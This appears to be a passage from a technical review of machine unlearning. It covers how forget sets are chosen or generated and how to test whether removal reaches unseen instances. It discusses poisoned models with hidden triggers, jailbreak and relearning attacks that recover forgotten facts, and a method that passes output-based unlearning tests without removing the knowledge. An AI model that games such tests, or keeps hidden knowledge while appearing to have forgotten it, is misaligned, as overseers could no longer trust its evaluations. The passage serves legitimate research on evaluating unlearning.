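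Jha and colleagues count a passage as extractable if a model, given 100 characters of it, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100. Each unlearning request named 50 works. To select the text to unlearn, they compared keyword search in two corpora, a search for exact matching strings, and taking every passage of the requested works. They passed the selected text to RMU, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and UNDIAL, which trains a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage fall in extractable passages from the requested works, which should be high. The second is the percentage fall for all other works, which should be near zero. The figures are averages over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

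| Selection rule | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining corpus | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| Keyword search, later training corpus | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
| Exact matches | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| Every passage of the works | 100 / 84.9 | 100 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

No combination of selection rule and unlearning method suppressed only the 50 requested works. Models that stopped reciting those works also lost most of their ability to recite works outside the request. Selecting every passage also reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on factual questions about the works by 21.9 points with SimNPO, but by only 5.2 with UNDIAL. The method matters as much as the selection rule, since the same keyword-search results gave 10.5% suppression with one method and 98.2% with another.

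Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the table does not separate the effect of which text a rule selects from the effect of how much it selects, because the rules return different amounts of text and more text means more training steps. Taking every passage also means unlearning on the test passages, so the 100% for that rule does not measure generalisation to unseen instances.

The second figure in each cell does concern generalisation, and there is too much of it. The 50 songs are examples both of reciting these particular songs and of reciting memorised lyrics in general, so they don't determine which behaviour to remove. UNDIAL's result would suit a developer who wanted to stop all recitation, but it is a failure when the request covers only 50 named works. More passages from the same works would not show how far the removal should extend, but examples of what to keep, such as lyrics from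 other songs, might.

### Forget data written by a language model

If a developer can name the unwanted subject, a language model can write the examples. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, start with only a name, such as "biosecurity", and generate textbook material in three steps.

1. Ask the model for 10 subdomains of the subject.
2. For each subdomain, ask for 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, which gives 800 in total.
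3. Write five short textbook chapters for each bullet point, split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

They used GPT-4o-mini as the writer and tested the result on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with three methods: RMU, Circuit Breaker and ELM. Their score is half the percentage fall in accuracy on the unwanted subject, minus half the average percentage fall in general ability. The table averages the published scores over the six combinations of model and method.

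| Source of the forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, or the novels themselves | 22.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Generated textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Documents filtered from web-scale text | 14.5 | 7.4 | – |
| Simple list of generated facts | 8.7 | 14.1 | – |

The textbook did worse than the expert set on biosecurity. Its lead on cybersecurity depends on one case in which the expert set badly damaged Mistral's arithmetic, and without that case the expert set is slightly ahead. Its lead on Harry Potter is larger, but some entries in the published table contradict one another, so its exact size is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues describe the textbook as comparable to expert data, which seems fair for two of the three subjects.

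They attribute its success to variety. When they removed the bullet points and the audience levels, the sentences became more alike and the biosecurity score fell from 17.8 to 12.7. Removing the subdomains as well brought it to 14.2, so the score did not fall steadily as variety declined. On Harry Potter, going straight to chapters lowered the score from 28.1 to 21.7. On cybersecurity, removing any of the steps made little difference.

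This seems at odds with the finding that 5% of a forget set is enough, but a small random sample can still be varied, with a little of everything in the full set. A list of key facts, however long, may cover only the obvious part of a subject. When Zhu and colleagues used such a list with RMU to remove biosecurity knowledge from Llama, accuracy on the hazardous questions did not fall.

Mistral could also write its own forget data about as well as GPT-4o-mini, so the pipeline does not need a stronger model. However, someone must name the topic of the textbook it generates, so the pipeline cannot be used to remove a trigger that nobody has identified.

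### When the known examples are a biased sample

Most experiments with few known examples draw them at random. Triantafillou and colleagues define unlearning so that the known set must contain representative examples. Examples from user complaints are rarely representative, because people report what they notice and what bothers them.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about drug doses, and nearly all the complaints concern painkillers, though painkillers account for only 40% of the dangerous answers. If unlearning removes 95% of the bad advice about painkillers but only 30% of the rest, it removes 56% overall (0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 30). A developer who checks the repair against further complaints will see something close to 95%, because those complaints will also mostly concern painkillers. These figures are invented, but the same problem can arise whenever the known examples don't represent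 the whole behaviour.

Collecting more complaints from the same users does not help much, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. The method may also pick up an accidental feature that the reports share. If every reported question is in English, the model might become cautious about doses in English but still give dangerous answers in Spanish.

How serious this is depends on how the model represents the two groups. RapidUn also removed the behaviour for trigger variants missing from its examples, but the poisoned model already treated those variants like the ones included. The face classifiers forgot too little when the supplied photograph was unusual. Neither experiment imitates how users report faults, so the size of the gap in practice is uncertain.

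### When some known examples are innocent

Wrongly flagged examples do more harm in some unlearning methods than in others. Retraining still worked when Delta-Influence flagged some clean images, but gradient ascent, NPO and RMU train the model against every example in the known set, including any that were wrongly flagged.

Suppose 3 of 15 images are innocent and the other 12 share a trigger. The 12 all push the weights in a common direction, while the innocent images, if unrelated, push in different directions. The trigger should therefore dominate, and training on clean data can repair much of the damage. Innocent examples cause more trouble when they resemble one another. For example, a keyword search for "virus" collects articles about computer viruses as well as biological ones, and a method may then suppress both.

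The forget sets that Zhu and colleagues built by filtering suggest how much general ability a model can lose when its forget set includes harmless text. With Circuit Breaker, their biosecurity set lowered Mistral's MMLU score from 59.6% to 28.6%, while the expert set lowered it only to 59.4%. With RMU, a cybersecurity set that other researchers had scraped from the web cut Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.3% to 1.8%. These sets also differ from the expert ones in style and quality, so harmless text may not be the only cause of the losses.

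An example that teaches the unwanted behaviour can also teach something the model should keep. In the experiment on online comments, the comments with swear words helped the classifier recognise toxic comments that had no swear words. Deleting all the comments with swear words therefore hurt its performance on the comments it was meant to keep.

### Search further, or rely on the method?

A developer who plans to retrain has to keep searching until very few bad examples are left, at least when removing a behaviour set off by a trigger. The same is true for random label errors, whichever method the developer uses.

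When a behaviour's examples share something, a method that trains against them directly can start with far fewer examples. After that, more examples of the kinds already known help little. RapidUn gained less from each doubling of its known set, and RMU gained nothing from the last 95% of the WMDP articles. An example of a new kind, such as a complaint about a different drug or a trigger in a different position, helps far more. Searching outwards from the known examples tends to find similar ones, so the developer may do better to sample the model's behaviour in areas that no report has covered.

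Time spent on the retain set may be better still. A small set of hand-checked clean examples, like the 120 that RapidUn used, prevents the repair from teaching the behaviour again. The set should also include harmless examples that resemble the behaviour, such as ordinary sevens or correct advice about doses, because they limit what the method removes.

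## Testing whether removal reached unseen instances

A developer who uses every known example in the repair has none left for testing it. Researchers who planted the behaviour themselves don't have this problem, and can measure the result separately on four groups of inputs:

- the known examples, which the method received
- the undiscovered examples, which stayed in the training data
- fresh instances, which call up the behaviour but never appeared in training
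- inputs that the behaviour does not concern, to measure utility

Suppose the training data contain 500 crossed sevens labelled 2, and the method receives 50 of them. The researchers also write 200 new crossed sevens. The original classifier classifies all of these as 2. Here is an invented result after unlearning.

| Group | Images | No longer read as 2 | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 50 | 98% | 60% |
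| Undiscovered | 450 | 42% | 36% |
| Fresh | 200 | 40% | 35% |
| Other digits | 5,000 | – | 99% |

The generalisation gap is 98 − 40 = 58 percentage points. A developer who checked only the known images and the other digits would see an almost perfect repair, although the classifier still misclassifies most crossed sevens as twos.

The undiscovered and fresh images need separate rows because the model has trained on the undiscovered images but not the fresh ones. It may have memorised some undiscovered images individually, in which case removal will be lower on that group. The retraining reference should also have its own column. If a classifier trained without any mislabelled sevens still classifies 5% of the fresh sevens as twos, the target for removal is 95%.

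The number of fresh images also affects how precise the result is. With 200, the margin of error on the 40% figure is about 7 points either way, compared with about 30 if there were only ten.

The developer of a real system can't fill in the undiscovered row but can simulate it. With 15 known sevens, the developer could give the method ten and leave the other five in the training data with their wrong labels. Repeating this with a different five each time would test all 15. But the same search found all 15, so this test can't cover kinds of crossed seven that the search missed. Writing new crossed sevens in different handwriting would test the repair on a wider range.

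### What the known set cannot show

A membership inference attack can fail on every known example while the behaviour remains, so Triantafillou and colleagues call it an established test for untraining but the wrong one for unlearning. They suggest that the attack's success on other examples of the behaviour would show that unlearning had failed. Its failure on those examples would not show that the behaviour is gone, because a crossed seven with hundreds of near-duplicates has a memorisation score close to zero. The attack therefore has little to detect on the undiscovered images, whether or not the fault remains. Showing the classifier a new crossed seven is a simpler and better test.

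Low accuracy on the known examples' training labels is just as ambiguous. In the invented result, the model stopped labelling 49 of the 50 known images as 2, but it labelled only 30 of them as 7, the correct digit. It gave the other 19 a different wrong label. Healing therefore needs to be measured separately, against the correct labels, as in the last column of the table.

### Choosing settings

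Unlearning methods have settings, such as a learning rate or a cut-off, and the developer must choose them without seeing the undiscovered examples. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because, as Goel and colleagues point out, the model with the best overall accuracy may still do badly on the affected inputs, especially if these are a small share of all inputs. Checking whether the model now classifies the known examples correctly would be better, but the developer may not have their correct labels. Goel and colleagues therefore tuned SSD using the average of validation accuracy and the share of known examples whose predicted class changed. This rule can mislead when some of the original predictions were correct. For example, if the poison makes a model answer "airplane" and a tenth of the known poisoned images really do show airplanes, a perfect repair would change only 90% of the answers.

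| Setting | Validation accuracy | Known answers changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 92% | 90% | 91 |
| Harsh | 84% | 100% | 92 |

The rule selects the harsh setting, although that setting lowers accuracy by eight points. It also counts a change from one wrong answer to another as a success. And because it is computed only on examples the method received, it would give a high score to the classifier with the 58-point gap.

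The search Schoepf and Foster use in Potion avoids validation accuracy, which undiscovered poison can distort, but it still evaluates the repair using only the known examples.

A developer could also choose the settings using a different behaviour. In LACUNA, the test bed that stores details about invented people in chosen weights, Boglioni and colleagues tuned each method on one group of people and tested it on another. A developer could similarly plant a practice fault in a copy of the model, find the settings that remove it from unseen instances, and use them on the real fault. How well this works would depend on how closely the practice fault resembles the real one.

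### Test sentences far from the known text

New instances can be too easy a test if they closely resemble the known examples. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, generate sentences that draw on the known text but lie far from it in the model's internal representation. They aim to test the measures researchers use to judge unlearning, so they do not rank unlearning methods.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the known text.
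2. Take a known sentence and have the original model continue it.
3. Alter the continuation to move its internal representation away from those of the known sentences.
4. Rephrase it, drawing each word from a mixture of both models' predictions that favours the fine-tuned copy.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, then keep the sentence only if it passes three checks.

A new sentence must pass three checks. First, fine-tuning on the known text must have made it clearly more probable. Such a rise means the model learned something from the known text that also applies to the new sentence. Second, the sentence must be about as fluent as the known text. Third, its average distance from its 100 nearest known sentences must be at least 1.5 times the usual distance between known sentences and their neighbours.

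Jia and colleagues used NPO and RMU to unlearn three texts from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The texts were a fantasy novel, a set of toxic comments and the biosecurity articles from WMDP. The researchers then applied seven measures, including the probability of the text, membership inference scores and prompts optimised to extract a sentence. The table shows counts of their published results, with any average difference of more than half a standard deviation treated as real.

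| Text | New sentences look less forgotten | Little difference | New sentences look more forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 | 4 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 25 | 2 |
| Biosecurity articles | 15 | 20 | 7 |

Jia and colleagues report that the measures gave different results for the known text and the new sentences in 77 of 126 comparisons (61.1%). The new sentences looked less forgotten in 68 of these, made up of 30 of the 63 comparisons after NPO and 38 of the 63 after RMU. They looked more forgotten in the other nine, eight of which came from a single measure that adjusts for how well a text compresses. Differences tended to grow when the researchers required a greater distance from the known text.

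The results are consistent with a failure to generalise but don't prove one. Jia and colleagues didn't compare against a retrained model because retraining is too expensive. Language models wrote the new sentences, and such sentences may be more predictable than a novelist's even to a model that never saw the novel. This could explain part of the difference on the novel.

An experiment with fan fiction has a different weakness. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 novels and their fan fiction, then unlearned one novel with NPO. Judged by a membership inference score, the fan-fiction sentences furthest from the novel looked least forgotten. But the model had trained on the fan fiction, so the score was arguably right to identify those sentences as training data. The experiment is more useful as an example of partial discovery, where the novel is the known set and its fan fiction is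 related training data that the method never received.

Jia and colleagues advise against adding the new sentences to the unlearning data, since this would be like training on a validation set. For the same reason, a developer who writes fresh instances and uses them in a repair can no longer use them to test that repair.

### Asking for the same fact in other ways

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) test unlearning on real facts that models already know. Their benchmark, SUITE, has four topics: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts to forget, and the benchmark tests each fact in three ways.

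- A direct question names the topic: how many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?
- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic: which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?
- An indirect question leaves out the name: how far into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?

Every question also has ten paraphrased variants and five fill-in-the-blank variants. One language model wrote the training variants and another wrote the test variants, so a method can't succeed by learning one model's style. Indirect questions appear only in the test. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any question reveals it.

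The table shows the Challenger results for Llama-3.2-3B. The first two result columns come from models trained only on direct questions about the facts to forget. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term, PDU limits how far utility may fall, and JensUn trains the model towards a short refusal.

| Method | Facts revealed, direct questions | Facts revealed, all questions | All questions, after training on SUITE |
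|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 100% | – |
| GradDiff | 0% | 16% | 4% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 12% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 36% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% |

NPO and RMU seemed to work when the test used only direct questions, but other questions revealed almost every fact. For NPO, most of these failures came from reverse questions, and adding such questions to the training data largely fixed the problem. This is consistent with the idea that examples of a new kind help more than additional examples of the same kind.

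It also makes the last column a less demanding test, because the model has now seen reverse questions, though the indirect questions are still new to it. Adding the indirect questions to the direct ones raised the share of facts revealed from 8% to 12% for NPO and from 8% to 68% for RMU. The NPO increase is one fact out of 25.

### How far forgetting should extend

Removing too much is also an error. After training on direct questions with GradDiff, JensUn, RMU or JensUn++, the model answered none of the questions about permitted facts closest to the topic, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight. The original model answered 44% of them. With most methods, the model also failed when the word "Challenger" appeared in an unrelated question, such as one about its spelling. RMU's disruption affected every capitalised "Challenger" but not the lowercase word.

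Peleg and colleagues explain this by saying that the retain set defines the effective forget set. The 25 known facts fit several possible behaviours: knowing about the disaster, knowing about the shuttle, or responding to the name "Challenger" at all. A retained question about the shuttle's first flight rules out the second, and one about Challenger Deep, the deepest point in the ocean, rules out the third.

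SUITE therefore includes permitted questions at 16 levels of closeness to the topic, from the shuttle itself to other accidents and space missions, and reserves the five most distant levels for testing. Other questions copy the form of a forbidden question with a different subject, or reuse its words in another context. Training on this richer set improved overall accuracy on permitted questions for five of the six methods, all except NPO, which fell from 40.8% to 39.8%. GradDiff's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, close to the original model's 51.1%.

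A test for the crossed sevens should likewise include uncrossed sevens, genuine twos and other characters with a bar, such as a crossed zero. Any loss of accuracy on these would show that the method had removed more than the fault.

### JensUn++

Peleg and colleagues also introduce JensUn++, a method that teaches the model to answer questions about the forgotten facts with a refusal in an ordinary sentence. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The method keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original on permitted questions and moves them towards the refusal on forbidden ones.

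The training also starts some answers with a random number of words from the original answer and then requires the refusal. The model therefore learns to stop partway through, which should help when an attacker supplies the opening. If L_f is the forgetting loss and L_r the retain loss, the method minimises

L = λ_f · s · L_f + λ_r · L_r, where s = ‖g_r‖ / (‖g_f‖ + ε)

Here g_f and g_r are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's output scores, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The factor s stops the forgetting loss from dominating early in training, when the model hasn't forgotten anything and its permitted answers haven't changed. The method also pairs each permitted question with a forbidden one of the same form, so the model has to tell them apart by content.

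In the main test, Llama-3.2-3B had to forget the four topics one after another.

| Method | Facts revealed, any question | Nonsense answers | All permitted questions right | Closest permitted questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 0.4% | 53.2% | 44.0% |
| GradDiff | 38% | 84.1% | 47.4% | 17.3% |
| NPO | 29% | 25.3% | 43.3% | 24.0% |
| PDU | 33% | 79.6% | 51.8% | 30.7% |
| JensUn | 14% | 77.2% | 50.0% | 25.3% |
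| JensUn++ | 3% | 0.0% | 51.6% | 38.7% |

On Ministral-3-3B, JensUn++ cut the share of revealed facts from 88% to 3%, but accuracy on the closest permitted questions fell from 38.7% to 29.3%. Role-play, other jailbreaks, and questions in French or Spanish raised the share of revealed facts by at most two percentage points for any method. The researchers chose all settings using Llama on the Challenger topic, so the other topics and models are a fairer test of the method.

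These results cover only new wordings of facts that the method received. A few-shot test would withhold some of the 25 facts from training and check whether the model forgets those too, which SUITE does not do. A researcher could easily run such a test with SUITE's training questions by training on five facts about the disaster and asking about the other 20.

### How many test instances are enough

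Even a comparison with a retrained model can mislead if it uses only the wordings from training. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models some invented facts to forget and others to keep, and trained reference models on the same material without the facts to forget. They then made 820 unlearned models with various methods. Models that looked close enough to the reference on the trained wordings still had a loss on reworded versions of the facts to forget that was 2.82 nats lower than for facts never learned. Each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so much of the knowledge remained.

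Yang and Yeung also propose a test that needs no retrained model, only the base model from before the facts were learned. For each forgotten fact, it takes the unlearned model's loss on new wordings and subtracts the base model's loss:

d = loss of the unlearned model − loss of the base model

It does the same for invented facts that neither model learned. If the forgetting worked, the two sets of differences should be similar. Lower values for the forgotten facts mean some knowledge remains. General damage to the model raises the loss on both groups, so it should not look like forgetting.

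The test ranks all the differences together. With m forgotten facts and n never-learned ones, the smallest p-value it can give is

1 / C(m + n, m)

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. Four of each allow only 70 arrangements, so the p-value can't go below about 0.014. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 unlearned models at a time and needed a value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so no model could fail, however much it remembered. With 16 never-learned facts there are 4,845 arrangements and the test works. This is useful in the few-shot case, because a developer with only four withheld instances can still write as many never-learned ones as the test needs.

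The larger test rejected 498 of the 820 models, including 77% to 87% of those treated with methods that train on a loss, such as gradient ascent and NPO. Subtracting a task vector extended the forgetting to new wordings more effectively, but it damaged facts the model was supposed to keep. Passing the test was weak evidence of success, since only 28% of the models that passed were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent.

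Yang and Yeung then tried to pass the tests without removing the knowledge. They subtracted a fixed amount from the output scores of the answers to be forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, this passed every test based on the model's outputs.

### Did the method change the right weights?

LACUNA makes it possible to check unlearning inside the model because Boglioni and colleagues chose which weights would store each person's details. They divided the people into six groups, three to forget and three to keep, and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. After unlearning, they scored every weight by how much it changed, or by how far the change reversed the original training.

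Precision here is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set scores higher than one from outside it. A value of 1 means perfect targeting, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, SimNPO had the highest precision of the ordinary methods, at 0.515. It suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method given the right weights, which had a precision of 0.915, so output tests alone would hardly have distinguished the two.

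The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times for the forgotten details. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which first estimate where the facts are stored, leaked a large share of the email addresses. Those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with the method that targeted the right weights leaked the fewest. For numerical details such as phone numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as that method did. So a method can resist this attack without targeting the right weights, at least for some kinds of data.

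LACUNA's randomly scattered storage is also artificial, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store a memory in any particular place. The methods received data on everyone the test later covered, so the results show how deeply they removed known examples, not whether the removal spread to undiscovered ones. Researchers could use the same design to test that spread by withholding some of the people in a group from the method.

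### Suppression or deletion

Most developers don't know which weights hold a behaviour, but they can test how easily it comes back. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) cites earlier work in which a little fine-tuning or prompting restored content that a model had apparently forgotten. After a few-shot repair, the developer can briefly retrain the model on some instances of the behaviour and test it on others. If the behaviour also returns on the instances left out of retraining, the repair may have suppressed it without deleting it.

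The test needs a control, because any model can learn a regular behaviour from a few examples. Here is a hypothetical result of briefly retraining on ten crossed sevens labelled 2.

| Model | New crossed sevens read as 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 5% | 80% |
| Retrained without any mislabelled sevens | 2% | 30% |

The reference shows how much of the fault a model can learn from the ten images alone. The extra 50 points suggest that the unlearned model had kept part of the fault.

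*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows that the test can mislead without this control. An image classifier retrained without one of its ten classes recognised none of that class's test images. After a relearning procedure, it recognised between 12.2% and 54.1% of them, depending on the class. A developer who saw a similar rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for evidence of hidden knowledge. A fixed pass mark doesn't solve this. When Yang and Yeung set one for their own relearning test, the retrained reference met it in only 7 of 45 cases.

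Retraining on other material gives clearer evidence, because that material can't teach the behaviour again. Fine-tuning on one person's phone number doesn't reveal another's, so if the second number returns, it must still have been in the model. A developer could fine-tune the repaired classifier on correctly labelled digits that include no crossed sevens and see whether the fault reappears.

If there is no retrained reference model, the developer could use a new behaviour of the same kind as a rough control. They could teach the repaired classifier to read crossed zeros as eights and count how many examples this takes. If the old fault returns after three examples and the new one needs 30, the classifier has probably kept part of the old fault. If the old fault takes more examples than the new one, the result is harder to interpret, because some methods make a behaviour slow to relearn without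 removing it, and longer or different training might still bring it back.
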